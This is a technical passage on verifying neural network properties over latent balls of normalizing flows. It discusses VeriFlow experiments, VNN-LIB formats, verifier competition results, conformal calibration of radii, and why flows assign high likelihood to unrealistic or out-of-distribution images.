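For additive autoregression, the equations are again the same in both directions, but the direction affects the bounds. In the forward direction, each coordinate's shift depends only on the layer's inputs, which the solver has already bounded. In the inverse direction, the shift depends on coordinates the solver has just bounded, so errors can build up from one coordinate to the next. It is therefore better to make F the forward direction in a flow built from these layers, so that the bounds on z reach every conditioner directly.

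## Posing the query and running a verifier

Most verifiers read one file with the network and another with the property, then generate the constraints for each ReLU, so users rarely write them out. Until recently, the standard property file could refer to only one network. A query over a learned distribution involves at least two networks, the flow and the network under test, and a global robustness query uses the network under test twice.

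### Networks as part of the specification

Xie and colleagues developed a general way to pose such queries, which they call neuro-symbolic verification. If nobody can write a condition as a formula, a trained network can replace the formula. Their example is a car that must brake whenever a stop sign appears in its camera image. Since no one can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, a second network g learns to recognise one. The property then becomes "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate". They call g a specification network and recommend training it on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors.

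A property in their language has a precondition on the networks' inputs, a list of assignments that name each network's output, and a postcondition on inputs and outputs. A query over a flow looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | ‖z‖₁ ≤ r |
| Assignments | v ← F(z), y ← f(x) |
| Postcondition | if v = x, then ψ(y) |

The condition v = x passes the flow's output to the network under test. It belongs in the postcondition because the precondition may mention only inputs. The 2026 version of *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid et al.) uses a shorter notation with the same meaning, x ← F(z) followed by y ← f(x).

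To reduce the property to one ordinary query, Xie and colleagues replace each assignment with the formula that encodes its network. The property now says that the precondition and the assignments together imply the postcondition. The solver looks for a solution to the negation:

precondition and assignments and not postcondition.

If the query has no solution, the property holds. (The theorem is misprinted, with the property holding if the negation is satisfiable.) The query negates only the postcondition and leaves the ReLU formulas unchanged, so it can be run on specialised solvers such as Marabou, which can enforce a ReLU constraint but cannot express its negation. The query doesn't need to identify which network is the specification.

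Xie and colleagues implemented this by extending Marabou's input language, tracking which variables belong to which network, and changing how it reports counterexamples. The core of the solver needed no substantial changes. They ran 2,200 verification tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. On MNIST, one task timed out and all the others ended in a counterexample. On German traffic signs, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, the solver proved for every network the property that the classifier gives a sign's label whenever a network trained to detect that sign detects it. All the networks were tiny. In the autoencoder queries, for example, the classifier and the autoencoder had ten hidden neurons each. The experiments show that an existing solver can handle such queries, but they provide little evidence about larger networks.

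Contradictory constraints are easier to write by mistake when a query contains several networks. For example, a wrong sign in one inequality could leave the ball empty, and the solver would then report any property as proved. A simple safeguard is to run the query once without the negated postcondition. The solver should return some point z, and F(z) should look like a likely input.

### Joining the networks into one file

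VNN-LIB is the verification community's standard format for properties, and is used alongside a network stored in ONNX. Version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input and one output. It has no declarations, so names beginning with X refer to input values and names beginning with Y refer to output values.

The usual workaround is to connect the output of F to the input of f, joining the two ONNX graphs into one that maps z to f(F(z)). In the 2024 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues did this because both of their verifiers, Marabou and ERAN, could read only one network. The contest's benchmarks with image generators use the same method.

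Joining the graphs turns x into an intermediate value, which a version 1.0 property cannot refer to. To require pixels between 0 and 1, the user has to copy x to the outputs of the joined graph. One benchmark in the 2026 contest, built on the runway generator, has a property that compares the network's output with its input. Its designers similarly added a skip connection that copies the input to the output, followed by a linear layer that makes the comparison.

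Such additions can also describe the latent ball. An ℓ∞ ball is easy, because it only requires a range for each input. For an ℓ1 ball, the difficulty is that Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that version 1.0 lacks. The joined graph can compute the norm itself, since

|zᵢ| = 2·ReLU(zᵢ) − zᵢ.

Adding these values gives an extra output N. The property file then limits each zᵢ to between −r and r and requires any violation to satisfy N ≤ r. For MNIST, this encoding adds 784 ReLUs. A tool based on bound propagation will still start from the whole box, and may use the condition on N only when it checks the outputs.

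In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to joining graphs for two reasons. If a query uses the same network twice, the solver treats the two copies as unrelated parts of one large graph and cannot share bounds between them. The verified file also differs from the files used in practice. A mistake at the join can then change the property unnoticed, for instance if the flow produces pixels between 0 and 1 but the classifier requires values with mean zero. Comparing the outputs of the joined graph and the original networks on the same latent vectors should reveal such errors.

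### Why global robustness needs the classifier twice

In a local robustness query, the image x* is fixed, so the user can compute its label in advance. The solver only has to check whether any nearby image gets a different label, so one copy of the classifier is enough. In a global query, the central image also varies. The solver must compute both its label and the perturbed image's label, which requires two copies of the classifier.

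Abu Zaid and colleagues define a classifier as globally robust over a flow F if, for every z in the latent ball and every image x′ within distance ε of F(z), it gives F(z) and x′ the same label. A counterexample is therefore a likely image F(z) and a nearby image x′ with a different label, where x′ doesn't have to be likely.

If the distance is the largest change to any pixel, bounding it takes two inequalities per pixel, or 1,568 for MNIST. Requiring different labels is harder to encode because the classifier can assign digit i to the first image and a different digit j to the second in 90 ways. For each ordered pair, 18 inequalities require the scores for i and j to be the highest for their images. The negated postcondition joins the 90 cases with "or".

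A single graph can still encode the whole query, with the perturbed image written as x′ = F(z) + e, where each eᵢ lies between −ε and ε. These bounds on e replace the distance condition. The graph takes z and e as inputs and outputs f(F(z)) and f(F(z) + e), so it contains the flow once and the classifier twice.

With a separate flow for each digit, one copy of the classifier is enough if the user instead asks whether every image within ε of a likely zero gets the label 0. The graph then computes only f(F(z) + e), and a counterexample needs some other digit to score at least as high as the digit 0, so there are nine cases to check. This requirement is stronger than robustness because e can be zero, which means the classifier must also label every likely zero correctly. The query will fail if the flow's level set contains images that are not zeros.

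### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version of the format that can describe these queries without joined graphs. A query now begins by declaring one or more networks, each with named inputs and outputs, and its assertions can relate the variables of different networks. The worked example, with a ball of radius 3.89 and the property f(x) ≤ 5, needs the following content:

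| Part of the query | Content |
|---|---|
| Flow | input z and output x, with two numbers each |
| Network under test | input a with two numbers, output y with one |
| Connection | a₁ = x₁, a₂ = x₂ |
| Ball | z₁ + z₂ ≤ 3.89, z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3.89, −z₁ + z₂ ≤ 3.89, −z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3.89 |
| Negated property | y > 5 |

For a robustness query, the user declares the classifier twice and marks the second declaration with the keyword `equal-to`. This keyword specifies that both declarations refer to the same network, so the solver can share bounds between them. Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, marks networks with matching structure.

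The grammar that Roy and colleagues define allows only variables that belong to the declared networks, so a user cannot introduce the auxiliary variables uᵢ that keep the description of an ℓ1 ball short in high dimensions. One solution is to declare a small extra network that copies its input to its output, and to use its 784 inputs as the uᵢ. Another is to have the flow's graph output the norm, as before. A base distribution with the ℓ∞ norm avoids the problem.

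ONNX still has no formal semantics, and its set of operations changes between versions, so Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to the ONNX version used by the network files. If the files use different versions, the solver should report an error, so a user should export the flow and the classifier with the same version. Queries also state a numeric type for each input and output, because networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic while many solvers work with real numbers.

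### Which tools accept the query

In the 2026 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues could run their global robustness query only in Marabou, because α,β-CROWN did not support that type of specification. Marabou did not enter the 2026 contest, and it was not among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Neither contest therefore shows how fast Marabou is compared with the current leaders.

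The 2026 contest was the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0. All 24 benchmarks in its regular track came in both versions of the format, and four in the extended track came only in the new one. One of the four, isomorphic-acasxu, uses the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It appears to relate two networks in each query, but its designers had not yet supplied a description. The table gives the six highest-ranked tools' scores in the regular track, out of 2,400, and the number of queries each solved in three benchmarks that resemble the flow query. In the two generator benchmarks, the proposers had already joined an image generator to a second network.

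| Tool | Regular-track score | Generator and MNIST classifier (72 queries) | Generator and distance estimator (21 queries) | isomorphic-acasxu (50 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 72 | 20 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 72 | 20 | 38 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 72 | 19 | 40 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 72 | 16 | none listed |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 57 | 11 | none listed |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 72 | 7 | 32 |

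So α,β-CROWN can now handle at least some queries of a kind it did not support when Abu Zaid and colleagues ran their experiment. PyRAT's developers say they also added support in 2026 for properties with several networks. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall.

However, none of these benchmarks includes a flow. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs each, compared with 784 latent variables for MNIST. It is also unclear whether any of the isomorphic-acasxu queries feeds one network's output into another, as the flow query does. A tool could compare two networks on the same input without supporting such a chain. Ladner and colleagues note that tools handled most of the version 2.0 benchmarks but fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not recognize.

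The generator benchmarks are closer to the flow query because they contain such a chain. In the MNIST benchmark, which Marabou's developers proposed, the generator shears a fixed image. The image's 784 pixels are constant, and only the few latent numbers that control the shearing vary. In the other benchmark, a generator draws a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Only five numbers vary. The results suggest that a joined graph is the safest way to pose a flow query today, since every tool can at least read it. They don't show how the tools would perform with hundreds of free latent variables.

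The contest's record of incorrect results also matters when choosing a tool for proofs. In the regular track, Vibecheck and PyRAT had none, α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT had 94. Not all of these are false proofs, because the count includes cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample.

### Confidence in the centre and in the tail

In the 2024 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested whether a flow makes counterexamples more informative. They trained one flow per digit on MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, and joined it to a classifier with a single layer and an accuracy of about 90%. The property required that whenever the classifier answers with digit τ, its confidence exceeds a threshold δ. They defined confidence in terms of the ten scores:

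confidence = y_τ − (sum of the other nine scores)/10.

This is linear in the scores, so the negated property needs only ten inequalities. Nine make τ the highest-scoring digit, and one requires the confidence to be at most δ.

The first test checked for low confidence on typical images, using the digits 7 and 8 with δ = 17. Without the flow, the precondition allowed any greyscale image, and Marabou's counterexamples were noise. Adding the flow restricted the precondition to the most likely 1% of the learned distribution, and Marabou then found counterexamples that resembled a 7 and an 8.

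A counterexample from such a small set is a stronger refutation. The level sets are nested, so a counterexample in the most likely 1% also lies in the most likely 90%. A proof over the 1% set would be weaker than one over the 90% set, since it would leave 99% of the learned distribution unchecked.

The counterexamples may not reveal a weakness in the classifier. Suppose it gives the digit 7 a score of 18 and every other digit a score of 2. The confidence is 18 − 1.8 = 16.2, which violates the property with δ = 17. But the softmax function, which usually turns scores into probabilities, would give the digit 7 a probability above 99.999%. Adding the same number to all ten scores also changes this measure of confidence, but not the softmax probabilities. Abu Zaid and colleagues call the property a toy example and found that the choice of δ affects how typical the counterexamples look. Limiting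 the top score's lead over the runner-up would be a better way to find undecided images, and linear constraints can express that too.

The second test, on the digits 0 and 9, looked for high confidence among unusual images. A counterexample was an image that the classifier assigned to the digit in question with high confidence, with the threshold now at δ = 8. The counterexamples were again noise without the flow, but were recognisable, odd-looking digits with it. The classifier's labels for these digits were reasonable and only its confidence was too high, which is a more useful finding for someone who wants to improve it.

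The 2024 text gives conflicting descriptions of the precondition for this second test. One passage describes it as the least likely 10% without the last 1%. Another passage and its formula describe it as the most typical 1%, which is the set from the first test. The first description is more plausible because the images look atypical, but the result can't be tied to a definite probability.

Both tests compare a few images by eye, so they show that a flow can guide a solver towards digit-like counterexamples, but not how often it does. Abu Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders give visually similar results, so the flow's advantage is the probabilities it assigns.

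### Robustness for all likely zeros

The 2026 version replaces these tests with a timing experiment on robustness. Abu Zaid and colleagues wanted to know how many local robustness queries a user would have to run before one global query became faster. They trained a flow with one coupling block on full-size MNIST zeros, using an ℓ1 base distribution whose norm is log-normal. They kept the classifier small, a two-layer ReLU network with 91% accuracy, so that the timings would mainly reflect the flow.

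The experiments used two perturbation sizes. With ε = 0.001 the classifier was robust, so the verifier had to find a proof, while with ε = 0.1 it was not robust, so the verifier had to find a counterexample. Marabou ran the global queries, and both Marabou and α,β-CROWN ran the local ones. The table shows how many local queries took as long as one global query.

| Task | Local queries in Marabou | Local queries in α,β-CROWN |
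|---|---|---|
| Proof, ε = 0.001 | about 170 | about 160 |
| Refutation, ε = 0.1 | about 23 | about 7 |

The global proof took 3.7 seconds, and each local proof took about 0.02 seconds in either tool. MNIST has around 1,000 test images of each digit, and Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that a successful global proof could be faster than running local proofs on more than 20% of them.

Marabou behaved erratically when combining several networks, so they restricted the latent vectors to a small box in the high-density region instead of the intended level set. This box contained less than 1% of the level set. (In hundreds of dimensions, a box that fits inside an ℓ1 ball holds very little of the ball's probability.) To keep the comparison consistent, they also drew the images for the local queries from this box instead of from MNIST. They say the timings may be optimistic for the intended query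 but still indicate when a flow becomes worthwhile.

This caveat undermines the main conclusion drawn from the proof. A proof over the box does not cover the remaining 99% or more of the level set, and its running time does not reliably predict how long the full set would take. In the 2024 scaling test, Marabou's running time rose steeply as the set grew. The full query might have taken minutes or days, or never finished.

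The break-even point also loses its practical meaning. If the box holds less than 1% of the probability and the flow matches the data, the global proof covers fewer than ten of the 1,000 or so test zeros, so it can't replace local proofs for most of them, which was the argument for using it. Ten local proofs would take about 0.2 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds for the global one. The global proof also covers the infinitely many other images in the box, but a count of local queries doesn't measure the value of that coverage.

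The perturbation in the proof was also very small, at ε = 0.001. MNIST pixels have 256 grey levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 neighbouring levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. No other 8-bit image is therefore within ε of a given one. The uniform noise that VeriFlow's training adds to each pixel can be almost four times as large as ε. A proof at this radius is more useful as a test of the verifier's speed than as a guarantee about the classifier.

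The refutation is more secure. If the box lies entirely inside the level set, a counterexample found in the box is also a counterexample to the intended property. A solver might take more or less time to find one in the full set, so the break-even points of 23 and 7 remain uncertain. They also reflect differences between the tools, not just the benefit of the flow, because both compare the same global run in Marabou with local runs, and α,β-CROWN took about three times as long as Marabou for each local refutation.

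The experiment showed that Marabou can process a 784-dimensional flow together with two copies of a small classifier, and can complete a proof over a small box in seconds. Whether any tool can complete a proof over the most likely 90% of zeros is still unknown. With the joined graph for z and e, the user could run that query in Marabou without relying on its handling of several networks, and use the same file with α,β-CROWN.

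## Checking the learned set against real data

A proof over a latent ball covers every image the flow makes from that ball, but those may differ from the images the network will receive. If the set leaves out real inputs, the proof covers less than the user thinks. If it contains unrealistic inputs, the verifier may return one of them as a counterexample even when the property holds for every real input. Images held out of the flow's training give a fairly reliable estimate of how many real inputs the set leaves out. Unrealistic inputs are harder to test for because there is no dataset of them.

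### Comparing the latent norms

The user maps each held-out image x to its latent point z = F⁻¹(x) and computes the norm of z. If the flow has learned the data correctly, these norms follow the same distribution as the norms of samples from the base distribution. In the 2026 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues compare the two distributions with a probability–probability plot (PP-plot) and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic.

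Each point on the PP-plot corresponds to one radius, with the share of the base distribution inside that radius on the horizontal axis and the share of real images inside it on the vertical axis. For a perfect flow, every point lies on the diagonal. If the curve passes through (0.90, 0.85), the ball that should hold 90% of the images holds only 85%. The KS statistic is the largest vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal.

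For the flow trained on the digit 0, the KS statistic was 0.0375, so the share of tested images inside each ball was within 3.75 percentage points of the ball's label. The ball labelled 90%, for example, held between 86.25% and 93.75% of the images. The p-value was 0.152, so a perfect flow would show a gap at least this large in about 15% of samples. Abu Zaid and colleagues use a threshold of 5%, so the flow passed. Some digits did not pass directly. The curve for digit 5 was closest to the diagonal, and the curve for digit 1 was furthest from it.

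A flow that passes the test can still be inaccurate. The statistic and p-value imply a sample of about 900 images, for which the test only rejects gaps above about 0.045. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap for digit 0 could be as large as 0.08, so the ball labelled 90% might hold only 82% of all zeros. The p-value also depends heavily on the sample size, so the gap and its margin of error are more informative than the pass or fail result. A flow with a gap of 0.1 on 100 images passes with p = 0.27, while a much better flow with a gap of 0.01 on 50,000 images fails with p < 0.0001.

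The test needs so few images because it reduces 784 numbers to one, the norm. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that tests comparing whole distributions are hard to extend to high-dimensional data and can lose statistical power there. However, using only the norm discards all information about direction.

### Comparing signs and directions

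A radial density depends only on the norm, so each latent coordinate should be positive as often as negative. With the ℓ1 norm, the coordinates' absolute values, divided by their sum, should also be uniformly distributed over all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

Abu Zaid and colleagues check the signs with a binomial test on each coordinate, as one would test whether a coin is fair. They check uniformity with the energy distance, which compares the average distance between points from two samples with the average distance within each sample. To make chance failures unlikely across hundreds of tests, they divide the 5% threshold by 2 × 784, which gives about 0.00003.

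The flow for digit 0 failed both checks. Only about half of the 784 coordinates passed the sign test, even at this lenient threshold. With about 900 images, a coordinate fails if it has the same sign in more than about 57% of them. The uniformity test gave a p-value of zero to machine precision. MNIST's border pixels may be part of the reason, because they are almost always black and hardly vary except for the noise added in training, while a uniform direction requires all coordinates to vary equally.

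Real zeros therefore crowd into some directions of the latent ball and are rare or absent in others. The solver searches all directions alike.

### Does the learned set contain the true one?

Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude from these results that the learned level sets contain the true ones very well, but probably also contain some unrealistic inputs. The failed direction tests support the claim about unrealistic inputs, but the results don't establish containment, because matching norms show only that each ball holds the right share of the data.

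Suppose the learned set and the true level set each hold 90% of the real data. Then the share of the data in the learned set but outside the true one equals the share in the true set but outside the learned one. The learned set can therefore contain the whole true set only if its extra part holds no real data, and neither test establishes that it holds none.

For a counterexample with the two-dimensional Laplace base, suppose the real data's latent vectors have norms with exactly the right distribution, but 90% of the vectors have a positive first coordinate. The data pass the norm test perfectly, and the ball of radius 3.89 holds 90% of them. But at the same norm, the density is nine times as high on the right as on the left, so the true 90% set extends to radius 4.33 on the right and only 2.14 on the left. The learned ball therefore misses an outer strip on the right that holds 2.7% of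 the data, and includes a strip on the left, outside the true set, that holds another 2.7%.

A proof is useful if the ball holds a known share of real inputs, which a user can establish from data. The user rarely needs the exact true level set.

### Setting the radius from held-out images

If the real images' norms don't match the base distribution, Abu Zaid and colleagues replace the ball's theoretical radius with a quantile of those norms, so that the ball for probability q contains a share q of a calibration set. They suggest this recalibration for moderate discrepancies, with p-values between about 0.0001 and 0.05. A successful proof then covers that share of the calibration images and infinitely many variants of them.

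Split conformal prediction, a standard statistical method that reserves some data for choosing a threshold, turns this into a guarantee about new images. It requires no particular p-value. For the digit 0 and q = 0.95, it works as follows:

1. Train the flow and fix it. Keep 980 zeros, the number in the MNIST test set, out of training and out of any decision about when to stop training.
2. Compute the latent norms of these 980 images and sort them.
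3. Multiply 981 by 0.95, which gives 931.95, and round up to 932. Take the 932nd smallest norm as the radius r.
4. Prove the property for every z with norm at most r.

Now draw one more zero from the same source. Together with the calibration images, there are 981 zeros, and nothing distinguishes the new one from the others. Its norm is therefore equally likely to take any of the 981 places in the ranking. It lies inside the ball if it takes one of the first 932 places, which has probability 932/981, or just over 95%. (Ties can only increase this.) If the proof succeeds, a failing image must lie outside the ball, so

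P(failure) ≤ P(norm > r) ≤ 49/981 < 5%.

An inaccurate flow makes properties harder to prove, but the bound and any proofs remain valid. For example, an untrained flow with F(z) = z would give a valid bound, but its ball would contain every image whose pixel values sum to at most r, including a great deal of faint static, so the proof would almost certainly fail.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 980 images, the ball usually holds between 93.6% and 96.3% of all zeros. Setting the radius to the 943rd smallest norm instead gives 95% confidence that the ball holds at least 95% of them. Trying several radii and keeping the largest one for which the proof succeeds would bias the result. Subtracting 3.9 percentage points from the share of calibration images inside the ball corrects for this, because it gives a lower bound on the share of all zeros inside that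 holds for every radius at once with 95% confidence.

The calibration images must also be in the same form as the images the network will receive. If the user adds VeriFlow's training noise to them, the guarantee applies to noisy images. The guarantee also covers only new images from the same source, so zeros written by a different population need their own calibration.

### What the same images show without a proof

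A user could run the network on the 980 images. If the property holds for all of them, the failure probability is below about 0.31% with 95% confidence, because a network that failed more often would pass 980 independent tests less than 5% of the time. This is a much stronger bound than 5%, and it takes far less computation.

| Method | Failure probability, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Test 980 images, with no failures | at most 0.31% |
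| Proof out to the 943rd smallest norm | at most 5% |
| Proof out to the largest norm | at most 0.31% |

The proof can at best match the test's bound on the average failure rate, and to do so it has to cover the ball out to the largest of the 980 norms. The test should also come first, since a failing image inside the ball immediately refutes the property.

The proof guarantees the property for every individual input inside the ball, which no finite number of tests can do. If a rare way of writing zero becomes common, the test's 0.31% no longer applies, but the proof still covers every such zero inside the ball. When the network is in use, the user can also check whether each new image is inside the ball by computing its latent norm. A system that accepts only images inside the 95% ball would reject about 5% of zeros and never violate the property on the rest.

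### Why solvers return odd points

A ball can contain the right share of real images and still produce unrealistic counterexamples. In the 2024 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues report that solvers tend to choose extreme points of the latent set. The flow often mapped these points to unrealistic images, even when the set was supposed to represent the most typical 1%. They attribute this to the geometry of high-dimensional balls.

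The ℓ1 norm of a 784-dimensional Laplace vector is the sum of 784 independent absolute values, each with mean 1, so it is nearly always close to 784. The 1% ball has a radius of about 720, and the 99% ball has a radius of about 851. Restricting the set from the most typical 99% to the most typical 1% therefore shortens the radius by only 15%.

The norm also doesn't determine how the total is divided among the coordinates. In a random vector, the total is spread over all 784 coordinates, and the largest is usually around 7. But the 1% ball has 1,568 corners, where one coordinate is 720 or −720 and all the others are zero. The probability that a given coordinate of a random vector gets that far from zero is e^(−720), or about 10⁻³¹³. A corner nevertheless has the same density as any other point with norm 720. No such vector appeared in the flow's training, so the image it produces there is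 extrapolation. Solvers based on the simplex method often end up at corners, because a linear function on a region with flat faces reaches its maximum at a corner.

Replacing the ball with a box inside it avoids the corners but loses almost all of the ball's probability mass. The largest box inside the 1% ball limits each coordinate to 720/784 ≈ 0.92 in either direction. A single Laplace coordinate falls within this range with probability 0.6, but all 784 do so with probability near 10⁻¹⁷³.

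Abu Zaid and colleagues' remedy is the log-normal norm distribution, whose smaller norms are meant to bring the corners closer to what the flow saw in training. The size of the norm can't be the whole explanation, since a flow can absorb a constant rescaling of z into its weights. The spread of the norms makes a clearer difference, as these figures for 784 dimensions show:

| | Laplace | Log-normal norm (μ = 1, σ = 0.5) |
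|---|---|---|
| Radius of the 1% ball | 720 | 0.85 |
| Radius of the 90% ball | 820 | 5.16 |
| Radius of the 99% ball | 851 | 8.70 |
| Typical size of one coordinate | 1 | 0.0035 |
| Corner of the 1% ball, in typical coordinates | 720 | 245 |
| Corner of the 90% ball, in typical coordinates | 820 | about 1,490 |
| Probability of the largest box inside the 1% ball | 10⁻¹⁷³ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability of the largest box inside the 90% ball | 10⁻¹⁴⁷ | about 0.6% |

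With the log-normal norm, the 1% set has a tenth of the radius of the 99% set, so a small q keeps the solver near the centre. This helps the search for typical counterexamples in the 1% set, as in the 2024 experiments. For a proof over the 90% set, however, the corners are further out, relative to an ordinary coordinate, than with the Laplace base. The log-normal norm also explains how the box in the 2026 robustness experiment could hold a measurable share of the level set, although less than 1%.

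On 10 × 10-pixel zeros, the norms of the real images were more spread out than the Laplace base predicts, so the ball labelled 1% held more than 1% of the images and the ball labelled 99% held less than 99%. The log-normal base fitted the upper tail better but still did not match the lowest norms.

A user can also cut off the corners directly, which neither version of *VeriFlow* does. Adding the constraints −12 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 12 to the 90% Laplace ball removes at most 784·e^(−12), or 0.5%, of the probability. The largest possible coordinate falls from 820 to 12, so the solver also starts with much tighter bounds. The trimmed set is no longer a level set, but the conformal argument works for any ranking of images that the user fixes in advance. Here the user would rank them by the greater of ‖z‖₁ and 68 times the largest |zᵢ|, and again take the 932nd smallest value. The new set still has corners,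 where about 68 coordinates are 12 or −12 and the rest are at or near zero, but they are much less extreme.

Whatever the base distribution, images generated from the corners are worth checking before running a verifier. Abu Zaid and colleagues generated images from random points in the ball, random points on its surface, and the points where the surface meets the coordinate axes. If the images from the axis points look like noise, the counterexamples probably will too.

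### Bridges between classes

Some unrealistic inputs come from the flow's constant Jacobian determinant, so changing the norm distribution would not remove them. Draxler and colleagues prove that flows with this property are not universal, but errors in their density values matter little for verification if the flow still ranks data correctly by density. Its balls then contain the right inputs, and recalibration corrects the probability assigned to the radius.

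The bridges that a continuous flow leaves between clusters matter more. Draxler and colleagues trained a flow with a constant determinant on two clusters in the plane. The flow came very close to the theoretical optimum, except that it left a thin bridge of high density between the clusters. A flow with a variable determinant left no such bridge. A thin bridge holds so little probability that it hardly affects the likelihood score or the norm test, but a single point on it is enough for a solver to return a counterexample.

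Bridges follow from the shape of the ball. Shrinking a real image's latent vector z towards the origin generates a path of images F(s·z) as s falls from 1 to 0. The norm of s·z falls along the path, so a flow with a decreasing radial profile assigns every image on it at least as high a likelihood as the real one. Every such path ends at the central image F(0), so the paths from a 4 and a 7 together connect the two digits through images that may be neither. Generating a few dozen paths shows a user what the bridges look like.

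A learned norm distribution does not remove the bridges, because the set is still a ball. Training one flow per class removes the bridges between classes but not those within a class, such as between sevens with and without a crossbar. It also requires labels and one query per class, and each flow is trained on only part of the data, about 6,000 images per digit for MNIST.

A base distribution with several peaks, which Draxler and colleagues suggest but don't implement, could separate clusters without labels. Its level sets are not exact unions of balls, but a conformal guarantee doesn't need exact level sets. The user could rank each image by the distance from its latent vector to the nearest peak, calibrate one radius, and run a separate query for the ball around each peak. F maps balls that don't overlap to regions that don't overlap. It is an open question whether a flow would train well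 with such a base, so one flow per class is the safer choice for labelled data.

### When unfamiliar images look likely

Even a flow that fits its own data well can give a higher density to images of something else. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow with affine coupling and 1 × 1 convolutions, on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New pictures of clothing scored 2.958 and handwritten digits scored 1.833. Over 784 pixels, a typical digit is therefore about 10²⁶⁵ times as dense as a typical piece of clothing. Similarly, with a flow trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, pictures of house numbers scored 2.389 and CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464.

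They then replaced the affine coupling with additive coupling and kept the 1 × 1 convolutions, which makes the determinant constant and brings the design close to VeriFlow's. The flow still assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the photographs used for training. With a constant determinant and a Gaussian base, a higher density means a smaller latent norm, so the house numbers lay closer to the centre of latent space. A ball large enough to hold most of the photographs would also contain many house numbers.

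One explanation is that the coupling layers learn to predict hidden pixels from their neighbours, whatever the image shows. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that the layers of a RealNVP flow trained on clothing did this equally well on digits that the flow had never seen. In an additive flow, the inverse of a coupling layer subtracts such a prediction from each pixel, so the latent norm partly measures how poorly an image's pixels can be predicted from their neighbours, and smooth, simple images get small norms regardless of their content.

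A better flow would not necessarily solve the problem. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that an earlier paper derived. Let P be the real data, Q the unfamiliar data and p the learned density. Then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where KL(P‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P(x)/p(x)) over data from P, and the entropy H measures how varied the data are. For a perfect flow, KL(P‖p) is zero. The right side is still negative if P is more varied than Q by more than KL(Q‖p), and then the unfamiliar images get the higher average likelihood. Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to house numbers. With a standard deviation above about 0.01, the flow rated almost every noisy house number as less likely than the photographs it had trained on.

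A point with high density may also be atypical of the distribution. In a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 28 units away. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, note that the Fashion-MNIST flow gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one. They propose rejecting a batch of images if its average log-density is too far above or below that of the training data.

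Using this test in a verification query would mean excluding an inner ball, which requires the harder constraints used for a tail. This would remove blank images near the centre but keep the corners, which have the same norm as typical points. It would also keep unfamiliar images whose densities match those of real data, a limitation of the test that Kirichenko and colleagues point out. There is no reason to exclude the centre from a proof unless the property fails there.

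Another correction subtracts the log-density of a second model that has learned only the background. If both models are additive flows with Laplace bases, the difference of log-densities is a difference of two ℓ1 norms plus a constant, which can be written as MILP constraints. The query must then encode a second flow, which adds binary variables. Corrections based on an image's compressed file size have no comparable encoding.

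The simplest safeguard is to test the ball with images that don't belong in it. The user can run MNIST's 9,020 nonzero test digits backwards through the flow for zeros and count how many fall inside the calibrated radius, then do the same with blank, blurred and very faint images. Simple images deserve the most attention because the effect is not symmetric. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

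The problem persists for images. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as weaker detectors than dedicated discriminative ones for this reason. The problem is much less common in tables of measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, used the additive flow NICE to detect anomalies in 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. NICE had an average AUC of 85.8%, the best of 14 methods.

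They count a failure only if most other methods do clearly better, so a dataset that is hard for every method doesn't count. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUC was below 50%, but so were those of most other methods. They also chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUC on these same datasets, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. Still, the result supports using flows to verify networks that take a few dozen measurements as input. They attribute the result to the lower dimension and weaker correlations of tabular data.

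For images, some encouraging evidence comes from defect detectors that Abu Zaid and colleagues converted to uniformly scaling flows in 2025. These detectors read features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Additive coupling alone accounted for almost all of CFlow's gain, but it lowered FastFlow's AUC by about seven points until they added the LU maps. The third detector, U-Flow, reached the highest average AUC on MVTec AD, 94.5%.

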